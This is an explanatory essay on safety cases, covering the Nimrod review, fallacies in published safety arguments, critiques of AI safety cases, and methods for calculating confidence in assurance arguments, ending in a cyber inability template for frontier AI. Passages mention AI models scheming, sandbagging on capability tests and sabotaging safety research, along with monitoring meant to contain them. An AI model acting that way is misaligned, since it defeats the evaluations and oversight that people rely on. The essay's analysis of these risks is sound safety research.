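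Haddon-Cave's review also recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", and *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) repeated the point to nuclear engineers eight years later. The Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. British regulators instead teach the lesson in their guidance. The military manual on safety cases, MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as its example, and the nuclear regulator, ONR, gives its inspectors an appendix on the Nimrod's shortcomings.

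### Fallacies in published safety arguments

If the people who write a safety case are biased, reviewers need to be able to spot bad reasoning. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues tested this on a small scale in their 2006 paper *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. They found eight public safety arguments and chose three that readers could follow without specialist knowledge. One concerned a plan to fly aircraft closer together vertically over Europe, another a radioactive waste store in Swiss clay, and the third was a safety case for the whole of European airspace. Two of the researchers read each argument separately, marked the reasoning they thought was faulty, and then agreed on a final list.

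The list for the vertical-separation case has 29 entries. In most of them, the evidence had little to do with the claim it was meant to support. For example, four statements were offered for the claim that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but three of them established only that someone had specified parts of the training. The whole-airspace case had 14 flaws. Both readers objected that it argued for the safety of each region separately and ignored what happens when an aircraft passes from one controller to the next. The waste store case had the fewest flaws, with two. One was a statement that the analysis was "pessimistic", with no evidence that it was.

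Each reader often missed flaws that the other found. Both had independently marked only 8 of the 45 flaws on the final lists. This partly reflects how they counted, because one bad inference appears 15 times in the vertical-separation case and one reader stopped marking it after the first few. Counting that inference once does not improve the agreement, since both readers found only 5 of the resulting 31 flaws. In the vertical-separation case, each reader found two examples of ambiguous language, but they had none in common.

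The low overlap between the two readers suggests that both missed some flaws. In the whole-airspace case, one reader found ten flaws and the other found eight, including four of the first reader's ten. If the second reader caught the same share of all the flaws, 40%, there were about 20, and both readers missed six. This is a rough estimate from small numbers. Greenwell and colleagues were not trying to measure agreement, two of the three cases were preliminary, and a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Even so, a reviewer's failure to find flaws in a safety case is only modest evidence that its reasoning is sound.

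Greenwell and colleagues then compiled a checklist of 33 fallacies from five general lists. One that applies to the Nimrod is "arguing from ignorance", which means claiming something is true because nobody has shown it to be false. It is not a fallacy if the author can cite a thorough search for counter-evidence. Greenwell and colleagues left out wishful thinking because nobody writes it into a safety case openly, and they assumed that safety arguments do not contain deliberate deception. Three years later, Haddon-Cave's findings about the handover meetings cast doubt on that assumption.

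### What AI safety cases leave out

Feakins and colleagues think that AI safety cases risk becoming what Haddon-Cave called "paper safety", documents used to approve a decision without real scrutiny. Besides the missing arguments and the neglect of development, they criticise details of two proposals. The first would split the safety case into parts, such as one for a model's initial training, although decisions at one stage affect the others. It also implies that a developer's safety culture matters mainly for less capable systems, when it arguably matters more as models become more capable and harder to understand. The second would turn successful arguments into fixed standards, which removes the flexibility that made safety cases attractive. It also suggests reviewing a "risk case" alongside each safety case, but risk cases were meant to replace safety cases.

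They also object to how researchers decide which harms count. Some AI safety cases cover only catastrophes, with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that has learned the wrong goal is then a hazard from the start, or only once the expected damage passes the threshold. An aircraft engineer would record it from the start, because a hazard is a potential source of harm, and then assess how likely and how severe the harm is.

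They propose building the safety case on a continuous process of risk management. The developer lists the hazards, removes those it can, reduces the risk from the rest, and records the risk that remains. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept that risk or reduce it further. For example, the developer cannot remove from the training data every text that might help someone make a biological weapon, so it trains the model to refuse requests for such help and adds another safeguard for requests that still get through. The training may make the model more likely to flatter its users, and the risk owner has to accept that side effect explicitly. Their full diagram covers weapons and deceptive models, with separate controls for development, release and the period afterwards.

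These steps are sensible and would produce evidence that a test of the finished model cannot, but they offer little protection against the bias. The Nimrod safety case also had a numbered list of hazards, a team responsible for accepting the risks and an independent adviser. H73 was on that list and was still rated "Tolerable".

British safety law generally requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", a test that is hard to apply to extreme harms. It allows a developer to stop when further measures would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. Feakins and colleagues recommend this test for AI, but note that the severity of human extinction would appear to be infinite. If it were, no measure that reduced the risk would cost too much. The test also works only if someone can estimate roughly how much risk a measure removes, and for catastrophic risks from AI that estimate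 is often unavailable.

### Whether companies will produce strong safety cases

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that better methods will arrive in time. In early 2025 he considered a safety case showing that a company's AI had a very low chance of causing an existential catastrophe, perhaps below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. He put the chance of companies making such a case at less than 20% if, within four years, they built AI that outperforms the best human experts.

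Part of the difficulty is security, because the company would have to protect its models from theft by the most capable governments. Greenblatt thinks no company is likely to manage that so quickly. Most of the remaining difficulty is the risk of scheming. He gives about a 15% chance that a model's design and every test would look reassuring, and even then he would see a 3% chance that the model was scheming. Getting from 3% to 0.25% requires a further twelvefold reduction. The company could restrict and monitor the model so that it could do little harm even if it were scheming, but he sees about a 40% chance that the company couldn't reduce the risk tenfold this way and remain competitive.

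Greenblatt estimates that, on optimistic assumptions, earlier AI systems could add about six years' worth of safety research. Five of those years would come from systems that do research ten times as fast as people, and the company would first need a good argument that those systems were not sabotaging the research.

He doesn't expect companies to stop if they can't make the case. A pause of many years would ruin a company's competitive position. He also thinks an unusually responsible company often shouldn't pause alone, because it could use its models to reduce the danger from others. He expects most companies would continue even if they believed they were creating a 5% risk of existential catastrophe each year.

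All these figures are one person's judgement, and nobody can check how well calibrated they are. The conclusion about scheming is less fragile than the figures, because someone four times as optimistic would still start from 0.75%, three times the limit. The forecast of what companies would do is easier to doubt, since regulation or an alarming incident could change their incentives.

Joshua Clymer, who led one of the first papers on AI safety cases, is only somewhat more hopeful. He expects no high assurance against extinction-level risks for at least five years, but thinks careful researchers could become more than 90%, perhaps more than 95%, confident in a superintelligent system. They would begin with a model they had good reason to trust, have it check its successor, and repeat this with each new model. Ten steps at 99% confidence each would guarantee only about 90% overall, and even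 95% confidence leaves a 5% doubt, which is 20 times Greenblatt's limit.

They disagree more about whether writing safety cases is worthwhile. Clymer expects most of the benefit to be clearer thinking, and says that working on safety cases made him take seriously problems too rare to appear in tests. Greenblatt worries that writing them puts researchers in the position of arguing that a model is safe. Feakins and colleagues see this as the old complaint about paper safety, and reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. Both views could be right about different teams. Nobody seems to have compared researchers who write safety cases with researchers who only look for problems.

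Another specialist holds that any company wanting to release a potentially unsafe model should have to explain why it is safe enough. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, thinks researchers give too much attention to safety cases because they assume a political will that does not exist. For the near future, Clymer and Greenblatt prefer risk reports, in which a company publishes the dangers it has found without having to conclude that the model is safe. This reduces the pressure to reach a favourable conclusion, but the report's writers still work for the company that wants to release the model. Outside reviewers can help if they read the reports before signing, which QinetiQ did not do.

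## Twelve methods for calculating confidence in an argument

Since the 1990s, engineers have proposed ways of calculating confidence in a safety case, which might provide a check on biased writers and on reviewers who miss flaws. An assessor assigns numbers to each piece of evidence and each step of the argument, and a formula combines them to calculate confidence in the top claim. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such methods for the US space agency NASA. Five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster–Shafer theory or something close to it, and one takes weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody yet had good reason to rely on any of them when deciding whether to put a critical system into service.

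### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain statements in which arrows show which statements depend on which others. Someone has to supply a probability for each statement that depends on no others. For every other statement, they have to supply a table of conditional probabilities, which gives its probability for each combination of the statements it depends on being true or false. Software then calculates the overall probability of each dependent statement.

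Take the chatbot company's claim of fewer than one harmful answer per million requests, with its subclaims about ordinary requests (A) and deliberate attacks (B). Suppose assessors give A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.8, and treat them as independent. They also have to fill in the last column of this table:

| A | B | Probability of this combination | Probability that the top claim is then true |
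|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| True | False | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| False | True | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| False | False | 0.02 | 0 |

The 0.95 allows for requests that are neither ordinary use nor attacks, such as those sent by other software. The 0.30 is there because attacks may be rare enough for the overall rate to stay within the limit anyway. Multiplying across each row and adding up the results gives the confidence in the top claim:

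0.684 + 0.054 + 0.008 + 0 = 0.746.

This small calculation used six numbers, all of them opinions. Each extra subclaim doubles the table, so a claim with ten subclaims needs 1,024 entries unless the assessors replace the table with a formula. One of the twelve methods, by Zhao and colleagues, needs nine input probabilities and a table for every step of the argument. Graydon and Holloway point out that a full safety case may have thousands of steps.

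The advantage of a network is that it can represent causes that several parts of the argument share. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example about software that has passed its tests. The tests rely on an "oracle" to decide whether each output is right. If the specification is wrong, the software and the oracle may both be wrong, and the software can pass. In the paper's network, faulty software passes 33% of the time. Requiring evidence, before testing begins, that the specification is testable cuts this to 13%.

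The 33% cannot have come from Bloomfield and Rushby's printed table, which gives faulty software a 5% chance of passing with a correct oracle and a 30% chance with a bad one. Any weighted average of the two is at most 30%, and the printed inputs give about 14%. The mismatch barely affects their point, because they describe their inputs as "plucked from the air" and care more about how the parts affect one another than about the values. But this network has only nine inputs, and a decision-maker who saw only the final figure could not have noticed the mismatch.

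### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

An assessor who gives a claim a probability of 0.5 may have seen half the tests fail, or may have seen no tests. Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes these cases. The assessor divides one unit of belief into three parts: belief that the claim is true (b), disbelief (d), and uncertainty (u), the part that the evidence doesn't support assigning to either. If half the tests failed, the assessor might assign b = 0.45, d = 0.45 and u = 0.1, whereas with no tests u = 1.

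The theory also has a rule for combining independent sources that bear on the same claim. In an example from another of the twelve methods, by Ayoub and colleagues, engineers claim that a hazard occurs with a probability below one in a million. They have a fault tree, which is an analysis of the component failures that could cause the hazard, and some test results:

- Fault tree: b = 0.7, d = 0.1, u = 0.2.
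- Tests: b = 0.5, d = 0.2, u = 0.3.

Dempster's rule multiplies each part of the first by each part of the second. Three of the products favour the claim, because both sources support it or one supports it and the other is uncommitted:

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66.

Two products are contradictions, with one source for the claim and the other against:

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19.

The rule discards the contradictions and rescales what is left, so belief becomes 0.66 / 0.81 ≈ 0.815. Two moderately good sources together support a stronger conclusion than either does alone, which is reasonable if they are independent.

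Discarding contradictions is less reasonable when there are many of them. Suppose the engineers then obtain an operating record that counts heavily against the claim (b = 0.05, d = 0.90, u = 0.05). Combining it with the earlier result discards 74% of the total and gives b = 0.326, d = 0.660 and u = 0.014. The calculated uncertainty is under 2% even though the analysis and the operating record strongly disagree.

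Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, uses the same three parts and adds a base rate (a), the probability that the assessor would give the claim without any evidence. The expected probability is

b + a × u.

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, give the usual way to turn a track record into an opinion. With r successes and s failures,

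b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

The hospital with the discharge-letter model had seen three earlier drafting tools perform as well in daily use as in their trials. That gives b = 0.6, d = 0 and u = 0.4. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected probability that the next tool will do the same is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the base rate contributes 0.2 of that. If 180 of 200 earlier tools had done so, the expected probability would be about 0.9, and the base rate would contribute only 0.005.

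With no evidence at all, b = 0, d = 0 and u = 1, and the expected probability is

0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

This 0.5 comes entirely from the base rate. With a base rate of 0.01, the same lack of evidence would have given 0.01. Herd and colleagues note that people often set the base rate at 0.5 for a claim that is either true or false. That may do little harm when test results will soon outweigh it. But for a claim that a new kind of AI model could not cause a catastrophe, the choice of base rate may determine the result.

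The result also depends on how someone divides the claim. If a claim needs two independent subclaims to be true, and nobody knows anything about either, the expected probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With ten such subclaims it is below 0.001, even though nobody has learned anything new about the claim.

The chatbot's argument works out as follows. Let A be (b = 0.85, d = 0.05, u = 0.10) and B be (b = 0.70, d = 0.10, u = 0.20), both with base rates of 0.5. Their expected probabilities are then 0.9 and 0.8, the same as in the Bayesian calculation. For the combined claim that both are true, subjective logic gives

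b = 0.85 × 0.70 + (0.85 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.70) / 3 = 0.675,

d = 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.145,

u = 1 − 0.675 − 0.145 = 0.18.

The 3 in the first line applies when both base rates are 0.5. The new base rate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the expected probability is 0.675 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.72. The Bayesian network gave the same probability that both subclaims are true. If the assessors give the top claim a 95% chance of being true when both subclaims are true, and cautiously treat it as false otherwise, both methods give it a probability of 0.684.

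So the extra calculation doesn't change the final probability here. It is meant to show how much of that probability rests on evidence, but it does this imperfectly. The evidence for A and B directly supports only 0.85 × 0.70 = 0.595 of the 0.72, and the other 0.125 depends on the base rates. The rule counts 0.08 of that 0.125 as belief, which raises the belief in the combined opinion to 0.675. A reader who sees only the combined opinion would think the evidence is stronger than it is.

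### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each method's example. They then altered the example slightly, keeping its weights and formulas where they could, so that nobody could blame a bad result on unusual settings. Nine of the twelve methods gave an implausible answer. Graydon and Holloway could not judge the other three, because two lacked a reproducible example and they could not work out what the statements in the third one's example meant.

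The method of Ayoub and colleagues uses Dempster's rule when several pieces of evidence support the same claim, and an average when a claim has several parts. Their own example had two hazards. Graydon and Holloway gave the system 21. Mathematical proofs showed that the design had eliminated the first 20, and the fault tree and tests showed that the last was rare enough. Then they spoiled the evidence. In one version, someone had entered the wrong statements into the theorem prover, so one of the 20 proofs did not show what it was meant to. In another, the operating record showed the last hazard occurring far more often than the limit allowed. The table gives the calculated support for the claim that the engineers have dealt with every hazard:

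| Version | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| One proof is worthless | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| One hazard is occurring too often | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |

Ayoub and colleagues rejected a version of their own argument because its uncertainty was very high compared with its support. All three versions pass by that standard, including the one with a hazard that is plainly out of control. This happens because the method averages 21 equally weighted hazards, so a single one can't change the result by more than 1/21, or about 0.05.

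Graydon and Holloway also complain that the result depends on how engineers count the hazards. They merged the first 19 of the 21 hazards into one, leaving three, and report that support in the version with the worthless proof fell from 0.765 to 0.079. That would make an acceptable argument unacceptable, but the figure looks like an arithmetical slip. The three remaining scores are 0.800, 0.050 and 0.815, which average 0.555. Dividing their sum by the original 21 instead of 3 gives 0.079. The count still matters, since 0.555 is well below 0.765, but the uncertainty would be only 0.075, so the argument would pass under either count.

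The same complaint is more convincing when applied to Yamamoto's weighted-average method, which scores each claim from −2 to 2. Graydon and Holloway applied the method to a system with ten hazards, one of which the responsible engineer thought was probably not under control. The claim that the system was safe scored 1.85, or "strongly satisfied". Merging the other nine hazards into one lowered the score to 1.25, or "satisfied", although the system had not changed.

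Cyra and Górski's method avoids the problem with averages by multiplying confidence in the subclaims when all of them have to be true, but this creates another problem. Graydon and Holloway supposed that assessors had complete confidence that engineers had controlled 4 of a system's 20 hazards, very high confidence about 13 and high confidence about 3. The method returned very low confidence that the system was safe. That may be right, because 20 independent claims that are each 95% likely have only a 36% chance of all being true, although Graydon and Holloway call the result implausible. Their better objection is that the method gave the same rating to a system with almost no evidence about one of its hazards, so any threshold that rejected the second system would also reject the first.

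In the Bayesian network of Zhao and colleagues, assessors were 85% sure that they had found all of a system's hazards, and the calculated confidence in its safety was 89.5%. When Graydon and Holloway reduced the 85% to 0.1%, the calculated confidence fell only to 86.4%. Under this method, assessors who were almost certain that they had missed a hazard would still be 86% confident in the system's safety.

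A network from a European project called SERENE had a different fault. It assessed how often a system fails separately from how severe its failures are, and then combined the two. Graydon and Holloway described two systems with the same set of frequencies and the same set of severities. In one, the most frequent failures are the mildest, and in the other they are the worst. The second system's expected harm is at least 100,000 times greater, but the network rates both as equally safe.

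Sometimes the problem lies in a method's inputs rather than its formula. A method by Nair and colleagues uses questions about the people who compiled the list of hazards, such as whether someone independent checked it and whether there is information about their competence. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers with a long history of incompetence who work independently and have attended the right workshops. Their record counts as information about their competence, so every answer is favourable and the method gives very high confidence in their work.

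### The evidence behind the methods

Unaided judgement can also go wrong, so a counterexample to a method doesn't show that assessors would do better without it. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect method could still be the best available, but say its proposers would have to demonstrate this with experiments or historical records. They found two attempts to do this.

Cyra and Górski asked 31 Master's students to rate the conclusions of short arguments. The students' ratings typically differed from the calculated ones by about one category on the rating scale, and they differed almost as much from the students' own earlier ratings of the same arguments. This is mildly encouraging, but a close match was to be expected because the researchers had also used the students' answers to set the formulas. The students' ratings also don't show which ratings are correct.

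Nair and colleagues presented their method to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would make assessments more accurate. Thirteen agreed that it would and eight had no view either way, but none of them had any data on accuracy.

All the methods also need inputs that nobody has a reliable way to obtain, such as how strongly a given kind of test supports a given kind of claim. Most of the papers recommend asking experts, so the calculation still has the problems with expert estimates that readers might have expected it to solve. Hardly any of the papers explain how much confidence is enough to release a system, so an assessor who calculates 80% can't tell from the method whether that is sufficient.

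Graydon and Holloway argue only that these uses of probability theory are unproven, not that the theory is mistaken. They worry that a number can be worse than a vague opinion with equally little support, because the number looks more rigorous. The concern is fair, but nobody can find the step where a vague opinion went wrong. Their own mistake with the merged hazards was discovered only because they had published every input.

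### Checking the logic first

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the counterexamples arise from calculating confidence too early. In Assurance 2.0, their approach to building and reviewing safety cases, assessors first look for defeaters and decide whether each subclaim is true. They calculate confidence only if the argument passes this review. A worthless proof would fail it, so assessors would never average that proof with 20 good ones.

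The reply deals with the extreme cases, but only by leaving them to human judgement. It is less convincing for a subclaim that assessors accept with some hesitation. If they are 60% confident in one subclaim and 95% confident in each of 20 others, the average is 93%, which hides the weak subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby, who use averages when each subclaim covers a separate part of the problem, say that the calculation would draw attention to the weak one, but this is true only for someone who looks at the individual figures.

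They have a good answer to the example about the incomplete list of hazards, which is to treat completeness as a condition of the whole step and multiply by the confidence that the list is complete. If confidence is 90% that the engineers have dealt with the listed hazards and 85% that the list is complete, the result is 76.5%. If confidence that the list is complete drops to 0.1%, the result drops to 0.09%.

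Bloomfield and Rushby find the objection about counting hazards contrived. They say that an argument usually divides along natural lines, and that if someone splits a test campaign into ten parts, the assessor should assign less confidence to each part than to the whole. A consistent assessor would make that adjustment, but the formulas don't require it, and Graydon and Holloway's point was that an assessor following the published examples would not know to make it.

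### Does the 2026 method answer the counterexamples?

Earlier methods based on subjective logic covered only parts of an argument, but Herd and colleagues set out rules for a whole one. The assessor gives every claim, assumption and piece of evidence an opinion made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, then combines these opinions according to the purpose of each step. If a claim needs all its subclaims to be true, the assessor multiplies their opinions, as in the chatbot example. If any one of several safeguards would be enough, the assessor uses the equivalent rule for "or". If several pieces of evidence bear on the same claim, the assessor fuses them, with different rules for independent and dependent evidence.

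Herd and colleagues' most useful addition is to put a number on the warrant. Each step needs two further opinions, one on how likely the conclusion is if the premise is true and one on how likely it is if the premise is false. In their worked example, the first has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05, and the second is complete disbelief. Even with perfect evidence, belief in the top claim is only 0.86, because three steps each lose about 5%. With more realistic evidence it is 0.74, with 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty. The warrant values are illustrative, and they leave obtaining real ones to others.

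The calculation also covers assumptions. An assessor can either report a conclusion as conditional on an assumption or include doubt about the assumption in the final figure, but must not count that doubt twice. This would fix the problem with the incomplete list of hazards, since serious doubt about the list would lower confidence in the top claim. It also corrects an omission that Graydon and Holloway had found in an earlier subjective-logic method, where the completeness of the list was recorded in a box that was left out of the calculation.

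Herd and colleagues do not discuss the counterexamples, but their rules can be applied to the system with 21 hazards. Multiplying the probabilities for each hazard stops good evidence about 20 of them from making up for bad evidence about the other. With one worthless proof, the expected probability that the engineers have controlled every hazard is about 0.3%. But even when all the evidence is good, it is only about 3%, because it is the product of 21 probabilities of around 0.85. (Both figures use base rates of 0.5 and leave out any doubt about the warrant.) Merging 19 of the hazards into one, with the same evidence, would raise the 3% to 62%. The new rules would therefore reject this system even when all the evidence is good, whereas the earlier method would accept it even with the worthless proof, and the result now depends more on the number of hazards.

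The 3% figure is correct if the 21 doubts are independent. In practice they often overlap, because the same team used the same theorem prover for 20 of the claims. If the doubts overlapped completely, the probability that all the claims are true could be as high as 85%. The same 21 opinions are therefore compatible with any probability between 3% and 85%, depending on how much the doubts overlap, which nobody has estimated. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that evidence is often not independent, for instance when several measurements rely on the same dataset or AI model, and list this as a problem for future work.

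Conflicting evidence also remains a problem. Graydon and Holloway tested the earlier subjective-logic method, by Duan and colleagues, on an airport X-ray scanner. A strong proof indicated that the scanner's software was correct (95% belief, 5% uncertainty), but a test failed (95% disbelief, 5% uncertainty). Combining the two gave 49% belief, 49% disbelief and 3% uncertainty. A weak code inspection that found nothing wrong then raised belief to 51%. After also accounting for a timer that cut off the radiation, the method gave 91% belief that the scanner was safe, although an engineer would want to know why the test had failed before calculating anything.

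Herd and colleagues use the same formula for fusing independent evidence, so they would also get 49%, 49% and 3%. The uncertainty is low because it depends on how much evidence there is, not on whether the evidence agrees. Under their rules, a release argument that required the software to be correct would at least fail at that point, because multiplication would carry the 49% disbelief through to the conclusion. If the timer alone were enough, the conflict would again largely disappear from the final figure.

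### What practitioners use

Few practitioners seem eager to calculate confidence. Simon Diemert, Caleb Shortt and Jens Weber interviewed 19 people who work with assurance cases about how they assess confidence in a case. The most common methods were review by colleagues or others, looking for defeaters, and comparing the case with a checklist. The interviewees preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about calculated confidence. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, some doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number", or that the results would be trustworthy. The interviewees also described barriers to assessing confidence, including extra work, poor guidance, and difficulty interpreting the results.

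Nineteen interviews can't establish how common a method is across several industries. They are also weak evidence of which method works best, because people may prefer what they are used to. Herd and colleagues hope to automate part of the process. Better software could improve the guidance and reduce the extra work, but doubts about whether the numbers mean anything would remain.

There is also little evidence for the preferred methods. In Greenwell's study, for instance, the two readers mostly marked different flaws in the same arguments. Even a crude calculation could improve on that, but nobody can tell without comparing such calculations with the preferred methods.

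Graydon and Holloway suggested three tests of these methods. Researchers could give several assessors the same argument and see whether they calculate similar figures. They could ask several teams to write an argument for the same system and see whether the figures depend on who wrote it. Or they could collect old safety cases and check whether the systems with lower calculated confidence went on to have more accidents. The first two tests need only volunteers and a few arguments, but a method that always produced "medium" would pass both. Only the third would show whether the figures are right, and it would be hard to do because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential.

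## Assurance 2.0 applied to the claim that a model cannot aid cyberattacks

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets out an approach in which calculating confidence comes last. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Steve Barrett and colleagues tried the approach on a published argument that an AI model could not help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack. They worked out how sure assessors would have to be of each part of such an argument to be reasonably sure of the whole.

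### From evidence to acceptance

Every step above the evidence should be deductive if possible, as Rushby had already recommended in 2015. This usually requires an extra "side claim". In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a team argues that its software testing was sound because the test procedure was sound, the method of judging the outputs was sound, and the software tested was the software that will run. Those three premises don't rule out other problems, so the team adds a side claim that nothing else could have gone wrong. This makes the step deductive, and someone then has to find evidence for the side claim.

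At the bottom of the argument, assessors ask whether the evidence is weighty, meaning that it would look different if the claim were false. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, for evidence e and claim c, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)).

Here P(e | c) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. Suppose the claim is that a model lacks some hacking skill, the evidence is that it failed a set of hacking tasks, and a model without the skill would fail them 95% of the time. If the testers are good at getting a model to perform at its best, a model with the skill would fail only 5% of the time, and the measure is 0.9. If the testers made little effort, a model with the skill might fail 60% of the time, and the measure is only 0.23.

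High confidence after seeing the evidence is therefore not enough. An assessor who was 90% sure beforehand and is 91% sure afterwards has learned very little from it. Bloomfield and Rushby would usually have assessors describe these quantities with words such as "low" and "high" instead of numbers. Barrett and colleagues found no guidance on how much weight is enough. Once assessors accept the evidence, they treat the claim it supports as true while they check the logic of the argument built on it.

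They also have to look for defeaters, because human judgement is fallible and prone to confirmation bias (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024, *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*). A defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, that the evidence for it is unreliable, or that the claim doesn't follow from the evidence. Reviewers can also write a "countercase", a complete argument that the system is unsafe. Until someone deals with a defeater, the claim it targets and every claim above it count as unsupported. The developer can show that the doubt is mistaken, change the system or the argument to remove it, or accept it as a residual doubt if the risk is negligible.

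The assessors accept the case when they believe no credible new information would change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a case "indefeasible". Some doubts may remain, as long as the assessors have examined and consciously accepted them.

Assessors can apply this standard only to doubts they can think of, and a team that knows little about cyberattacks will think of fewer than a team of experts. Barrett and colleagues therefore want three rounds of challenge, by the people who wrote the case, by colleagues who did not work on it, and by outsiders. They compare this to a trial, where the biases of prosecution and defence roughly cancel. That works less well if the developer decides what the outsiders see. Still, Barrett and colleagues cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved said the reviewers found it partly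 because they had no strong wish to find the system safe.

### Counting the doubts removed

Eliminative argumentation, developed by John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein at Carnegie Mellon University, goes further and builds the whole case out of defeaters. Authors list reasons to doubt a claim and try to remove them one by one. If an inference is true by definition, they mark it "Is OK" and need not list any doubts about it, according to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024). They then report confidence as a count, writing 7|8 if they have resolved seven of eight doubts.

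Diemert, Shortt and Weber point out in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) that confidence is supposed to rise with each doubt resolved, but nobody has defined by how much. Resolving seven of eight doubts therefore does not give the claim a probability of 7/8.

When doubts differ in weight, a higher count can even go with a higher chance of being wrong. Suppose one doubt has a 40% chance of making the claim false and seven others have a 1% chance each. A team that resolves the seven small doubts reports 7|8 and still has a 40% chance of being wrong, while a team that resolves only the large one reports 1|8 and has at most a 7% chance of being wrong. The count also depends on how the doubts are worded. If the team with 7|8 splits one of its resolved doubts into ten, it can report 16|17 without having learned anything.

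A perfect count may also reflect a poor search. In Greenwell's study of published safety arguments, one reader found ten flaws in the case for European airspace, and a second reader found four more. If the search had stopped with the first reader and all ten flaws had been fixed, the count would have been 10|10 with at least four flaws remaining. Adding the second reader's findings would then have lowered the count to 10|14, even though the airspace was no more dangerous and more was known about it.

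So the count is useful mainly for tracking one team's progress through a fixed list. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording more about each doubt, including its severity, the assumptions behind it and, if someone dismisses it, why. That would let a reader tell the 40% doubt from the 1% doubts, if someone can estimate those figures.

Barrett and colleagues leave open whether resolving a doubt should make assessors more confident than they were before anyone raised it. Under ordinary probability, it should if they had already allowed for the doubt. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident and assigns 4 of the remaining 10 percentage points to the possibility that the tests were badly designed. Ruling that out raises confidence to 0.90/0.96, or about 94%. If the assessor had never considered the possibility, hearing about it should have lowered the 90%, and ruling it out mostly restores it.

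### The 2024 template for a cyber inability argument

In an inability argument, a developer claims that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a given harm, even without safeguards. In late 2024 this was the simplest argument available, and most developers already relied on it implicitly. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument explicitly for cyberattacks. It is a template for developers to fill in, so it contains no results for any actual model.

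The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The supporting argument has two branches, one for conventional attacks, which resemble past ones, and one for novel attacks.

For conventional attacks, the developer lists scenarios that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical person with no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model would not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". The developer needs to test only the easiest scenarios, on the theory that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that tasks easy for people are also easy for models, but a model might be weak at a beginner's task and strong at a specialist's.

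Nobody can safely test a model on a real power station, so the developer instead uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. The developer claims that the model scored below the apprentice's level, that the exercises are a good guide to real attacks, and that the testers drew out the model's full abilities. To support the last claim, the testers have to try different prompts, give the model tools and train it further on similar tasks. They also have to rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly, though Goemans and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of it.

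The argument about novel attacks relies instead on how the developer would react. A developer can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so it promises to watch for them after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline if necessary. This argument would apply equally to a model with considerable hacking ability. It also fails for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw the copies. Feakins and colleagues found the reasoning missing from this part of the template.

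Goemans and colleagues set no numerical limit on risk because they thought that linking test scores to one would suggest a precision that nobody could yet achieve. They also treated each claim as either true or false, and suggested that later researchers might attach probabilities to the claims.

### Seven components at 99.3% each

Barrett and colleagues did so for part of the argument about novel attacks, inventing the details they needed. In their version, the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. No past novel attack has cost more than $1 billion in the seven days after its detection, so the developer argues that an AI-assisted one would not either.

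Writing the argument out in this much detail exposes a flaw that is easy to miss in the original. The developer's seven days include the time it takes to detect the attack, but the historical record starts at detection. An attack would therefore not count against the claim if it did $5 billion of damage before anyone noticed it.

The seven-day response has three stages. The developer detects the attack within one day, revises the safety case within five, and takes the model offline within one more. Each stage has its own evidence and a side claim about that evidence, for example that a rehearsal of the shutdown was realistic. Barrett and colleagues assigned these probabilities for illustration:

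| Stage | Claim, given its evidence | Side claim |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Revise the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Take the model offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A seventh component, the side claim that the stages follow one another without delay, has a probability of 0.8. All seven must hold for the argument to work.

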